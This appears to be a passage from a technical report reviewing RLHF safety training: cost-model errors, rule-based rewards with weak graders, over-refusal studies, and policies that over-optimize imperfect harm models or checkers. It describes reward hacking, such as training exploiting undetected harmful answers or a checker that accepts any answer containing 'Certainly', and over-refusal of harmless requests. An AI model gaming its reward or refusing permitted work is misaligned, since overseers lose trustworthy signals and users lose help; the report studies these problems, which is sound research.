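The audit suggests that the CS-RLHF cost model is better than Safe RLHF's. Replacing it with Safe RLHF's lowers the share of safe responses by 11.3 percentage points under the adaptive multiplier and by 23.3 points under the rectified penalty. On JailbreakBench, the multiplier gives 28 fewer safe responses and the penalty 48 fewer. This report defines degradation by how much an error changes the policy, so if the audit is right, the adaptive multiplier degrades less. But the rectified penalty gives more safe responses with either cost model, so on these numbers a developer who had only the worse cost model would still choose the penalty.

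The difference in losses could still be due to chance. If the JailbreakBench counts are treated as independent, the gap between 28 and 48 losses by the human verdicts is about 1.6 standard errors, and the gap between 30 and 60 by WildGuard's verdicts is about 2.4. Neither figure accounts for differences between training runs, which can't be estimated from one policy per combination.

The errors led mainly to harm, with no consistent shift towards refusal. If the false alarms had trained the policy to refuse, the share of safe but unhelpful responses should have grown. On the team's own prompts, that share fell from 9.7% to 4.8% under the multiplier and rose from 3.3% to 7.3% under the penalty. On JailbreakBench, the number of such responses rose from 13 to 20 under the multiplier and fell from 12 to 10 under the penalty. However, these prompts mostly invite harmful answers, so they would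 not reveal much over-refusal of everyday requests.

The earlier formula for random errors predicts that too many false alarms in the cost model will make the policy more harmful. In the test on 1,000 labeled examples, the false-alarm rate was 91% and the miss rate was zero. If refusals trigger false alarms as often as other harmless responses do, the difference in expected flags between a harmful response and a harmless one shrinks to 9% of what it would be without errors. A penalty of 20 then works like a penalty of about 1.9. An adaptive multiplier can rise to make up for this, but a rectified penalty can't exceed its fixed weight. This is consistent with the larger loss under the penalty. The account is rough because the policies trained on graded scores, not flags.

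Another possible explanation is the scale of the scores. CS-RLHF's cost model usually scores harmless responses near 0 and harmful ones near 1, while Safe RLHF's scores in the printed examples all lie between 0.59 and 0.99. If the ablation used scores in that form, the same weight would have had less than half the effect with Safe RLHF's cost model, even if both models distinguished harmful from harmless responses equally well. Pandit and colleagues don't give the weights and limits for the four combinations, so a reader can't rule this out.

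The settings also leave some doubt about what the rectified penalty was. The main runs are listed with a weight of 20 and a limit of $-0.4$ or $-0.5$. Under Safe RLHF's sign convention, this means a limit of 0.4 or 0.5, which makes sense for scores between 0 and 1. Taken literally in the paper's own formula, no policy could meet the limit, so the penalty would never switch off and would be a plain fixed penalty of 20. Even under the first reading, a cost model that flags nine responses in ten would keep the average above the limit almost all the time. The combination of Safe RLHF's cost model with the rectified penalty may therefore be the closest available test of a plain fixed penalty with a bad cost model.

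Finally, the evaluation favored the CS-RLHF cost model. Its training examples came from the same collection as the team's evaluation prompts, and the labels followed the same unusually strict rule, which counts anything potentially useful for wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. JailbreakBench is more independent, but the collection includes 200 prompts designed to be similar in style to JailbreakBench's. Some of the drop after the swap may reflect a different definition of harm.

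### Group-relative training

More recent work on adaptive and fixed weights uses group relative policy optimization, which standardizes scores within a group of responses. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if developers combine reward and cost into $R-\lambda C$ before standardizing, changing the multiplier also changes the standard deviation by which the combined score is divided. Suppose reward and cost vary independently within a group, each with a standard deviation of 1. At $\lambda=1$, the combined score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so reward and cost each get an effective weight of 0.71. At $\lambda=10$, the standard deviation is 10.05, and the weights become 0.10 for reward and 0.995 for cost. The tenfold increase in the multiplier mostly reduces the weight on reward. With several constraints, raising the multiplier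 on one also reduces the weight on the others.

Their remedy is to standardize reward and cost separately before combining them. In a simple gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, policies trained this way kept to their constraints better and performed the task at least as well as before. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The paper argues against a fixed penalty because the result depends on a hand-chosen weight, and a policy may still choose a highly rewarded action that breaks the safety limit.

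Separate standardization also removes offset and scale errors from the comparison between responses. These errors can then affect training only through the average cost, which still determines whether the multiplier rises or falls. However, standardizing probably makes training more sensitive to random errors. If all the responses in a group are harmless and their costs differ only by noise, a fixed penalty on the raw scores keeps those differences tiny, but standardizing stretches them to the size of the gap between a harmful response and a harmless one.

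None of this work tests harmlessness training with a cost model known to be faulty. The same limited search, which covered papers from 2025 and 2026, found no experiment that trains language models under both an adaptive multiplier and a plain fixed penalty after adding label noise or a known error to the harm score, or after substituting a cost model of measured weakness. Cai and colleagues also used group-relative training in their noise experiments, but with a single reward for mathematics, so they had no weight on harm to adapt. A first test would need little new annotation. Developers could add 1.5 to every score from an existing cost model, repeat one run under each scheme, and check whether the constrained policy refuses more often while the fixed-penalty policy behaves as before.

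## Experiments that weaken the grader in a rule-based reward

Mu and colleagues used rule-based rewards to train the same policy with four graders of very different strength, a kind of experiment that is missing for cost models. The weakest grader did worse than chance on the yes-or-no questions it had to answer. Because of how the reward is built, weaker graders hardly changed how harmful the policy was, but they made it refuse more harmless requests.

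### From written policies to a reward

The method starts from two documents. A content policy lists the kinds of request that count as unsafe, here in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behavior policy assigns a response type to each kind of request. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about hurting themselves, also declines but acknowledges the user's distress and gently encourages them to seek help. The assistant should comply with all other requests, including those that only touch on a dangerous subject, such as a request to classify a hateful text. A moderation model, which detects unsafe requests, automatically sorts the training prompts into these types.

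During training, the grader checks each response against a list of propositions, such as "contains judgmental language" or "provides a complete and accurate response". There are 21 propositions, and each response type uses 13 to 18 of them. For each proposition, the grader gets instructions and a few examples and can answer only "yes" or "no". The reward uses the probability of "yes" rather than the answer. Mu and colleagues wrote the grader's instructions by hand and tuned them on 518 responses they had labeled themselves. The grader is a model trained only to be helpful, which they chose because it labeled disallowed content more precisely.

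The probabilities also determine how likely the response is to fall into each of five classes: ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of the propositions that define it, rescaled so that the five add up to one. The reward for a hard refusal therefore has 20 features, one for each of the 15 propositions and five classes.

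Each feature needs a weight. To fit the weights, the team had a helpful-only model write four responses to each prompt, with instructions that fixed their quality in advance. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with disallowed content. The correct ranking is then known without human labels. If $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, and $R_{\text{tot}}$ is the helpfulness reward plus the rule-based reward, the weights minimize the average of

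$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

over all such pairs. This "hinge loss" is zero once the better response leads by at least 1, so the weights have no reason to grow further. They become large enough to overrule the helpfulness reward where it prefers the wrong response. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives this as the intention: the rules should enforce safety preferences without changing the final reward more than they need to. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough.

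### A worked refusal

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to create a bomb. The content policy classifies this as criminal advice, which calls for a hard refusal. The model trained with rules answered, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." The model trained only for helpfulness also refused, but with a lecture that the team labeled judgmental. A third possible response would give the instructions.

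This example uses invented numbers and only three of the five classes. Suppose the grader gives the short refusal a probability of 0.95 for containing an apology, 0.98 for stating inability to comply, 0.02 for being judgmental and 0.01 for disallowed content. The product for the ideal class is $0.95\times0.98\times0.98\times0.99=0.90$, which becomes 0.97 after rescaling. Suppose the helpfulness reward model, which does not account for safety, gives the instructions the highest score. The three classes first have weights of 1, $-\tfrac13$ and $-1$, and then weights four times as large.

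| Response | Ideal, unacceptable, disallowed | Helpfulness reward | Total, small weights | Total, large weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0 | 0.95 | 3.81 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.26, 0.72, 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bomb instructions | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

The bomb instructions still have the highest total with the small weights, so training would encourage them. The large weights put the totals in the correct order with every gap greater than 1, so the hinge loss is zero.

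### Results with the strongest grader

The main experiment compared three versions of the Large policy. The first was trained only for helpfulness. The second also learned from human safety data, in which annotators rated responses from 1 to 7. An earlier attempt at this version had refused every harmless request because of an imbalance, which the team corrected. The third version used the rules. Researchers on the team then labeled the responses without knowing which policy had written them.

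| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.27% | 97.01% |

The percentages and their standard errors are consistent with whole-number counts out of 330 responses in the first column and 268 in the second. If these totals are right, the rule-based policy gave 9 responses with disallowed content and over-refused 8 times, while the policy trained on human safety data gave none and over-refused 41 times. At most about 70 of the prompts called for a refusal, so if all 9 disallowed responses were to those prompts, the rule-based policy answered about one in eight harmful requests. The 97.27% figure looks better because most of the prompts were harmless.

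Most of the 41 over-refusals were probably responses to real users' prompts. The policy trained on human data refused only 4.5% of the 198 harmless prompts from XSTest, according to an automatic check. The other harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and the team had selected them because the moderation model flagged them as unsafe. The human-data policy therefore seems to have over-refused mainly on prompts that the moderation model had also wrongly flagged.

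On 790 unsafe WildChat prompts, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from outside OpenAI, passed 95.2% of responses from the rule-based policy, 98.8% from the policy trained on human safety data, and 85.7% from the helpfulness-only policy. This independent evidence supports the ranking on safety. The rules reduced scores only slightly on four general capability tests.

The team ran its other experiments on the Medium policy. In most rows, the results appendix seems to list the harm and over-refusal rates under each other's headings. As printed, the policy trained on human safety data would over-refuse least, which contradicts the paper's text. The table below switches the two rates back, except in the runs with outdated data, where the printed order agrees with the text.

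| Training of the Medium policy | Without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human safety data, cut to 518 responses | 94.9% | 71.5% |
| Outdated safety data | 96.8% | 80.1% |
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Rules added to the human-data reward model | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Rules added to the outdated reward model | 97.9% | 90.8% |
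| Rules, hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Rules, hand-set weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Synthetic example answers, no rules | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Rules, no synthetic example answers | 95.8% | 88.8% |

Cutting the human data to 518 responses, the number the rule-based method needed, is one way to weaken a harm signal. Disallowed content rose from 0.7% to 5.1% of responses, and over-refusal rose from 24.7% to 28.5%. The team drew the smaller set from the full one and kept the same prompts for reinforcement learning, so the loss of data is the likely cause. Training a reward model on too little safety data seems to increase both kinds of error.

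The rules also reduced over-refusal when the underlying reward model was faulty. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3%, though disallowed content rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. Adding them to the one trained on outdated data halved over-refusal and slightly reduced disallowed content. The rules can correct a reward model that scores refusals too generously because the fitting procedure fits their weights to the total reward.

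### Results with weaker graders

Mu and colleagues kept the policy at Medium size and varied only the grader's size. They measured the graders' accuracy on the 518 hand-labeled responses and ranking errors on held-out synthetic responses. A ranking error is a comparison in which the total reward ranks another response above the ideal one.

| | XSmall grader | Small grader | Medium grader | Large grader |
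|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power relative to Large | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no questions answered correctly | 43.78% | 68.05% | 74.84% | 93.63% |
| Ranking errors, hard refusal | 5.18% | 0.85% | 0.57% | 0.28% |
| Ranking errors, soft refusal | 23.23% | 3.54% | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| Ranking errors, comply | 32.67% | 17.33% | 5.43% | 1.52% |

XSmall and Small, the two graders weaker than the policy, both rank hard refusals well, and Small is wrong less than one time in a hundred. On requests the policy should answer, Small is wrong about one time in six and XSmall one time in three.

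The trained policies reflected this difference, staying about equally safe across grader sizes but over-refusing more as the grader got weaker. In the report's notation, $\Delta H$ was close to zero and $\Delta O$ was positive.

Refusal style followed a U-shaped curve as grader size increased. With the smallest graders, the policy refused in the prescribed style, which Mu and colleagues attribute to those graders mainly encouraging refusal. With somewhat larger graders, it refused less often but in a worse style. Only the Large grader produced both good style and few needless refusals. A developer who looked only at harm and refusal style might therefore conclude that a very weak grader was working well.

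### Why weak grading led to over-refusal

A grader can answer most questions wrongly and still give a useful signal. The Medium grader was right only 29.07% of the time about whether a response stated inability to comply, yet the reward built on it misranked fewer than 1% of hard-refusal comparisons. The fitting step, which comes before training, can explain this. If a grader overestimates the probability of "yes" to a question, the error is much the same for two responses to the same prompt and cancels when their rewards are compared. If its probabilities are all too close together, a larger weight spreads them out. If it tends to give the opposite of the right answer, a negative weight corrects for that. Mu and colleagues presumably refitted the weights for each grader, since refitting takes minutes.

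High accuracy can be just as misleading. The XSmall grader correctly judged whether a response contained threatening language 2.85% of the time, and the Small grader 97.61%. Threats were presumably rare in the test set, so a grader that always output "yes" would score about 3% and one that always output "no" about 97%. A grader could get either result without being able to recognize threats. The XSmall grader's average accuracy of 43.78% is therefore a poor measure of how much information it supplied.

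However, fitting can only use information that the grader provides, and hard refusals are easy to recognize because the ideal one is a stock phrase, almost the same for every request. A good answer to a harmless question is different for each question, so checking it requires understanding both the question and the answer. Even the Large grader had the most trouble judging whether a response fully complied. It got 82.90% right, while XSmall got 37.02%.

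The helpfulness reward model was Large in every run, but it can't explain the good ranking of hard refusals, because on its own it didn't separate perfect refusals from flawed refusals or disallowed content. Most of the information behind XSmall's 5% error rate must therefore have come from the grader. The grader probably contributed little on requests that the policy should answer. The fit could have reduced the grader's weights to nearly zero and relied on the helpfulness reward, so an error rate of 33% suggests that XSmall's grades added little to that reward.

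With a weak grader, the policy still got a clear reward for refusing harmful requests but lost most of the extra reward for answering harmless ones. Refusals tend to spread to similar harmless requests. The rules for compliance normally limit that spread, but here they failed. The ranking errors fit this account but don't prove it, because they don't show whether the response ranked above a full answer was a refusal or a partial answer.

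The direction of the error therefore depends on which behavior a weak grader can still recognize. In this experiment, it could still recognize refusals. Most of the disallowed content was also easy to recognize, because the team had asked a model to write it. A response that apologizes, says it can't help and then gives the information in disguised form would be harder to grade, and a weak grader could end up rewarding harmful responses of this kind.

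### What the Large models still supplied

The experiment weakened only the grader. Large models still wrote the synthetic responses used to set the weights, served as the helpfulness reward model and evaluated the result. A developer whose best available model was as weak as XSmall would have no large model for these tasks.

The synthetic responses matter most for the finding on safety. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the policy on the ideal synthetic responses, including perfect refusals. Among the Medium policies, this fine-tuning without any rules raised the share of responses without disallowed content from 84.9% to 89.2%, nearly half of the full method's improvement. The policy in the grader experiment received the same fine-tuning with every grader. A run without the synthetic responses reached the same level of safety through the rules alone, but it used the Large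 grader. Nobody tested the XSmall grader without those responses, so its contribution to safety remains unclear.

A fair test requires an evaluator that differs from the training grader. The Large evaluator met this requirement in the runs with smaller graders but not in the run with the Large grader, which may have made that run look somewhat better. The smaller graders may also have performed worse because the team had presumably tuned the instructions for the Large one.

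Each result is an average over five checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) near the end of training, not over independent runs, so the experiment doesn't show how much over-refusal would vary between runs. The trend across four grader sizes is still more convincing than any single comparison would be.

### Requests assigned to the wrong rule

Even a perfect grader doesn't help if it applies the wrong rule to a prompt. Human annotators labeled the response types of the same prompts, and their labels give an estimate of how often the automatic labels were wrong. The annotators agreed with 85% of the automatic labels for compliance, 90% of those for hard refusal and 96% of those for soft refusal. They would therefore have refused about 430 of the 2,855 training prompts labeled for compliance and, judging from the totals, answered about 250 of the 2,537 labeled for hard refusal.

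If the human labels were right, about 13% of the prompts that deserved a refusal came with rules for compliance, and about 9% of those that deserved an answer came with rules for refusal. The earlier calculation predicts damage equal to these rates if the policy learns the rules assigned to each request, and much less if the errors average out. Mu and colleagues used each safety prompt only once, so the policy had little chance to learn individual assignments. In the automatic evaluation of the Large policy, about 6% of responses contained disallowed content and the over-refusal rate was about 5%. Both figures are below the label error rates, which suggests that some errors averaged out. The evaluation used different prompts, though, and the figure for disallowed content may cover harmless prompts too.

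The rules also provide a safeguard that the calculation left out. Disallowed content belongs to the worst class under every response type, including compliance. With the hand-set weights, for example, it scores $-1$, while an unwanted refusal scores $-\tfrac13$. If a request for malware is mistakenly assigned the compliance rules, a working malware program therefore still gets a lower rule score than a refusal, provided the grader recognizes it. A harmless request assigned the refusal rules has no such protection, because a full answer counts as unacceptable under those rules and only the helpfulness reward favors it. Mistakes in assigning rules should therefore cause over-refusal more readily than harm.

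Raising the proportion of hard-refusal prompts relative to compliance prompts similarly made the policy safer but also made it over-refuse more. A moderation model that flags too many requests would shift the mix toward hard-refusal prompts even if the grader never made a mistake.

### Hand-set and fitted weights

The team also set the weights by hand, using the same values for every response type. An ideal response scored 1, an acceptable one with flaws in style $\tfrac13$, an unacceptable or illogical one $-\tfrac13$, and a disallowed one $-1$. In another run, they multiplied all of these weights by ten.

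The hand-set and tenfold weights both produced safer policies than the fitted weights, but these policies over-refused more. With the fitted weights, 5.5% of responses contained disallowed content and the over-refusal rate was 6.3%. The rates were 3.8% and 9.7% with the hand-set weights, and 1.4% and 12.3% with the tenfold weights. The policy trained with the tenfold weights still over-refused only half as often as the one trained on human safety data, and was almost equally safe.

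Increasing the weights tenfold, which has the same effect as a tenfold scale error in the rule-based score, changed each rate by less than three percentage points. With a fixed penalty, Dai and colleagues found that raising the weight from 1 to 5 was enough to lose the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, although the two experiments are hard to compare because they used different measures. Rule-based rewards may be more stable, partly because they reward answering as well as refusing. Enlarging the whole score strengthens both, whereas a larger harm penalty pushes only towards refusal.

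Over-refusal still rose with the larger weights, possibly because the grader ranks hard refusals more accurately than answers. Larger weights also magnify the rule-based score's mistakes relative to the helpfulness reward, which might otherwise have corrected them. As far as the paper indicates, the experiment with weak graders used fitted weights. Hand-set weights would probably do worse with a weak grader, since they can't correct for a feature that points the wrong way.

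### Training a strong model on weak labels

A developer with only a weak grader has another option, which is to train a stronger model on the weak grader's labels and use that model as the harm model. Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies this kind of training. A weak model labels a dataset, a stronger one learns from those labels, and researchers compare it with its supervisor and with a strong model trained on correct labels. The usual summary is the performance gap recovered:

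$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and a strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024) used safety data to train a student model, the second-smallest GPT-2, on labels from a weaker supervisor, the smallest GPT-2. The student did better than its supervisor but not as well as a student trained on correct labels. Combining the votes of several weak supervisors produced better labels. A harm model can therefore be better than the weak labels it is trained on, at least for these small, old models.

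*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) adds a conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness. A weak model labels 4,000 examples for harmlessness, and a strong model learns either from these labels alone or from them together with a separate helpfulness signal. The worry is that the strong model could meet the weak model's standard on cases the weak model understands while favoring helpfulness on others. A developer who tested the strong model only on cases the weak model could judge would miss this.

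*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also studies learning harmlessness from weak labels, using models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and considers calibration as well as accuracy. The models predict which of two responses is more harmless from the difference between the responses' scores. No pairwise test can reveal an offset error, so a student with accurate and well-calibrated predictions could still be unsuitable for constrained training.

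All three papers test how well a model classifies or ranks a fixed set of texts, not texts that training has selected for high scores. Success in these studies is therefore better evidence of how to build a harm model than of how safely a policy can train against a weak one.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

In the more recent *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) change how training uses the graders but not the graders themselves. They train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their method, SEAR, rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. They argue that existing models tend either to avoid considering the harmful reading of a request, and so refuse anything that looks suspicious, or to pursue that reading and give a harmful answer. A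 model that works through the harmful reading first should be better at telling whether a request is harmful.

On harmful prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API scores the reasoning and the answer separately in several categories of harm. If $M$ is the highest of these scores, the reward is $\min(M,0.3)$ for the reasoning and $1-M$ for the answer. On harmless prompts, the reward is instead the average of the scores from a general reward model and from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the response is a refusal.

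This resembles the rule-based scheme in two ways. The type of prompt decides which reward applies, and refusing a harmless request directly lowers the policy's reward. The harm model never scores responses to harmless prompts, so its false alarms can't penalize the policy for answering them. False alarms can still reward excessive caution on harmful prompts, which can then spread to harmless ones. The scheme also depends on prompts being labeled correctly.

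Kim and Kumar use group-relative training and standardize the rewards for reasoning and answers separately. This removes offset and scale errors from comparisons between responses, so these errors should hardly affect the reward for safe answers. They can still affect the reasoning reward, because its cap of 0.3 applies to the score's actual value. If the Moderation API scored all reasoning 0.1 too high, the reasoning reward would stop growing once the correct score reached 0.2.

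When Kim and Kumar instead added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole text, the reasoning on harmful prompts kept getting more harmful. This tendency spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Answer safety had reached its maximum early in training, so the reasoning reward drove most of the later changes. With the same graders, giving each part of the text its own reward solved the problem. Over-refusal can thus depend on how training assigns the reward as well as on the harm model's accuracy.

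The finished model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and compliance with harmless prompts. A policy trained only with the reward for safe answers scored 0.892, and one trained with the summed rewards scored 0.910. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs for each of the three methods, which makes the comparison fairer but hides the variation between runs.

The combined measure is a quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(S^2+A^2)/2}$, where $S$ is the rate of safe responses under attack and $A$ the rate of harmless prompts answered. Unlike the F1 score, it favors unbalanced policies. A policy with 100% safety that answers 86% of harmless prompts scores 0.933, while one with 93% on both scores 0.930. A policy that refused everything would score 0.707, but its F1 would be zero. A higher score therefore does not establish that over-refusal fell.

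In another test, Kim and Kumar replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text and measured whether the final answer was still safe. On one set of harmful prompts, the average safety score was 0.901 for SEAR, compared with 0.869 for training on answer safety alone and 0.610 for an ordinary model of similar size. The Moderation API produced both these scores and the training reward, so the test would also miss any harm that the API misses.

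## Experiments in which training exploits the harm model's mistakes

Testing the harm model on a fixed set of responses can miss exploitable errors, because training changes which responses the policy writes. Training favors responses with low harm scores, including harmful ones whose harm the model underestimates. True harm can then rise while estimated harm keeps falling.

### How a harm model with 99% accuracy can fail

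In an invented example, a policy refuses 50% of harmful requests, and the harm model scores each refusal 0.1. The policy gives openly harmful answers to another 49%, and these score 1. It answers the remaining 1% harmfully in a form that the harm model doesn't recognize, and these answers score 0. With a cutoff of 0.5, the harm model classifies 99% of the responses correctly.

Now suppose the policy writes $n$ responses to each request and we keep the one with the lowest harm score. This procedure, best-of-$n$ sampling, is a simple stand-in for training, and a larger $n$ means stronger selection. The kept response is openly harmful only if all $n$ responses are, which has probability $0.49^n$. It is an unrecognized harmful answer if at least one of the $n$ responses is, which has probability $1-0.99^n$.

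| Responses per request | Average estimated harm | Kept responses that are harmful | Harm model's accuracy on kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 50% | 99% |
| 6 | 0.11 | 7% | 94% |
| 16 | 0.09 | 15% | 85% |
| 64 | 0.05 | 47% | 53% |
| 200 | 0.01 | 87% | 13% |

Selecting from up to six responses mainly removes open harm. With more than six, estimated harm keeps falling, but true harm rises and eventually exceeds its starting level.

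*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar illustration with five possible outputs. When the faulty score overrates two rare, poor outputs, selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. When the largest error is on the most common output, the true reward falls from the start. A fixed test set would easily reveal an error on a common output but could miss one on a rare output, which lowers the true reward only later.

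### What gold scores show

Measuring this effect with human judges takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimization.

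If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the drift penalty's weight) depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size of proxy, so proxy size affected the score by changing $\beta$, the rate at which over-optimization sets in. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then found that it held at up to 60,000.

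They also compared a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, both optimized against a proxy of only 12 million. The larger policy gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the weak proxy more than the smaller one did. A different kind of evidence suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a model that checks answers without a reference solution and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

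Random error can't easily explain a falling gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises both in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. The gold score grows more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Since it did fall, either the noise wasn't normally distributed or the errors depended on what the policy wrote.

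*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with newer models, starting from Alpaca-7B, like *Safe RLHF*. They divided the responses written during training into familiar ones and unfamiliar ones, which contained tokens that the proxy's training data gave no support for. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving familiar responses, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.10% of those involving unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar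 responses became more common as training went on.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models, but doing so didn't solve the problem in these tests, probably because the models tend to overrate the same unfamiliar responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues did better with their own method, which gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value.

### Whether an adaptive multiplier stops in time

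Constrained training may have an advantage here, because the multiplier stops rising once estimated harm meets the limit, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding every further reduction. The invented example supports this only if training includes a drift penalty of weight 0.1 and all three kinds of response are equally helpful. With a limit of 0.1 on average estimated harm, the multiplier then settles at 0.61 and 3.9% of responses are harmful, compared with 75% under a fixed penalty of 5. A fixed penalty of 0.61 would do as well as the constraint, but a developer would have to know that value.

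One condition is that harmless responses can meet the limit. Refusals score 0.1, so with a limit of 0.05, only harmful answers that the harm model doesn't recognize can bring the average score down to the limit. The multiplier then rises to 3.9, and half of all responses are harmful.

The other condition is that the helpfulness reward doesn't favor the exploit. If harmful answers earn 1 more in helpfulness than refusals, more than 99% of responses are harmful under either scheme, even with the limit of 0.1. About a tenth of the constrained policy's responses are openly harmful, because harmful responses the harm model doesn't recognize score 0 and leave room within the limit. This may be the more realistic case, since a harmful answer that escapes detection often gives users more of what they asked for than a refusal does.

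Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the idea in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, though their experiment didn't involve harm. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two scores. METEOR measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply, and an intent score measures whether the reply has the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question. They used the average of six other text metrics as the ground truth.

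To set the limits, they first trained policies on one score at a time, with no drift penalty, and the ground truth rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the ground truth as a function of both scores and set the limits at its highest point, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These joint limits worked better than limits found for each score separately, because the two scores are correlated. A limit on harm may likewise depend on how far training pushes helpfulness.

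Moskovitz and colleagues' two best methods keep the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring both scores, METEOR and intent, to reach their limits. In one, each score must be at least its limit, and its weight lies between 0 and 1. In the other, each score must equal its limit, and its weight lies between −1 and 1, so overshooting the limit counts against the policy. Over five runs each, both methods beat training with fixed weights of 0.5 for METEOR and 1.0 for intent. The comparison was fair to the fixed weights, since they were chosen using ten trial runs, as were the limits. When training lasted three times as long, the method with exact limits was also more stable than training with fixed weights. This is consistent with the idea that a fixed weight keeps rewarding a higher score after further increases have stopped being useful.

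The results also depended heavily on the limits. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but made performance level off lower, while setting them 10% too high led to over-optimization despite the adaptive weights, as the strict limit of 0.05 does in the example above. The method with minimum scores also went past its limit on intent, which may explain why it finished slightly behind. Safe RLHF is closer to this method than to the one with exact limits, because its multiplier can shrink towards zero but can't become negative, which would reward the policy for scoring higher on harm.

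Moskovitz and colleagues chose a ground truth so that it would show over-optimization, and they had to consult it to find the limits. They later automated the search by adjusting the limits during a single run of double length, but this also requires repeated access to the ground truth. Developers without such access don't know whether the harm limit they set lies before or after the point where the score becomes unreliable.

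When Dai, Chen and colleagues tested this kind of constrained training on Alpaca-7B, the adaptive weight kept the proxy score near its limit, as designed, but training was unstable and the gold score, used to measure true performance, kept changing. The average proxy score can stay the same while the policy replaces some responses with others that have the same proxy score but different true quality.

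None of these experiments has a gold score for harm. Chittepu and colleagues also plot helpfulness against harm without one, using their own cost model to score harm.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can learn

Research on verifiers, the programs or models that check answers in mathematics and coding, gives the clearest evidence on which errors matter. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a harm model missing a harmful response, and rejecting a correct answer corresponds to a false alarm.

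In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, starting from a perfect checker and adding one kind of error at a time. Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly slowed learning, as the formula for random errors predicts when there is only one reward. The outcome was very different when the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word. The table combines these results with others that Gupta and Joshi collected.

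| Error in the checker | Task | Score with the error | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, on 40% of questions | Mathematics | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Random, mostly wrong rejections | Coding | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| Random, mostly wrong acceptances | Coding | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | Decimal arithmetic | 64.3% | 85.6% |
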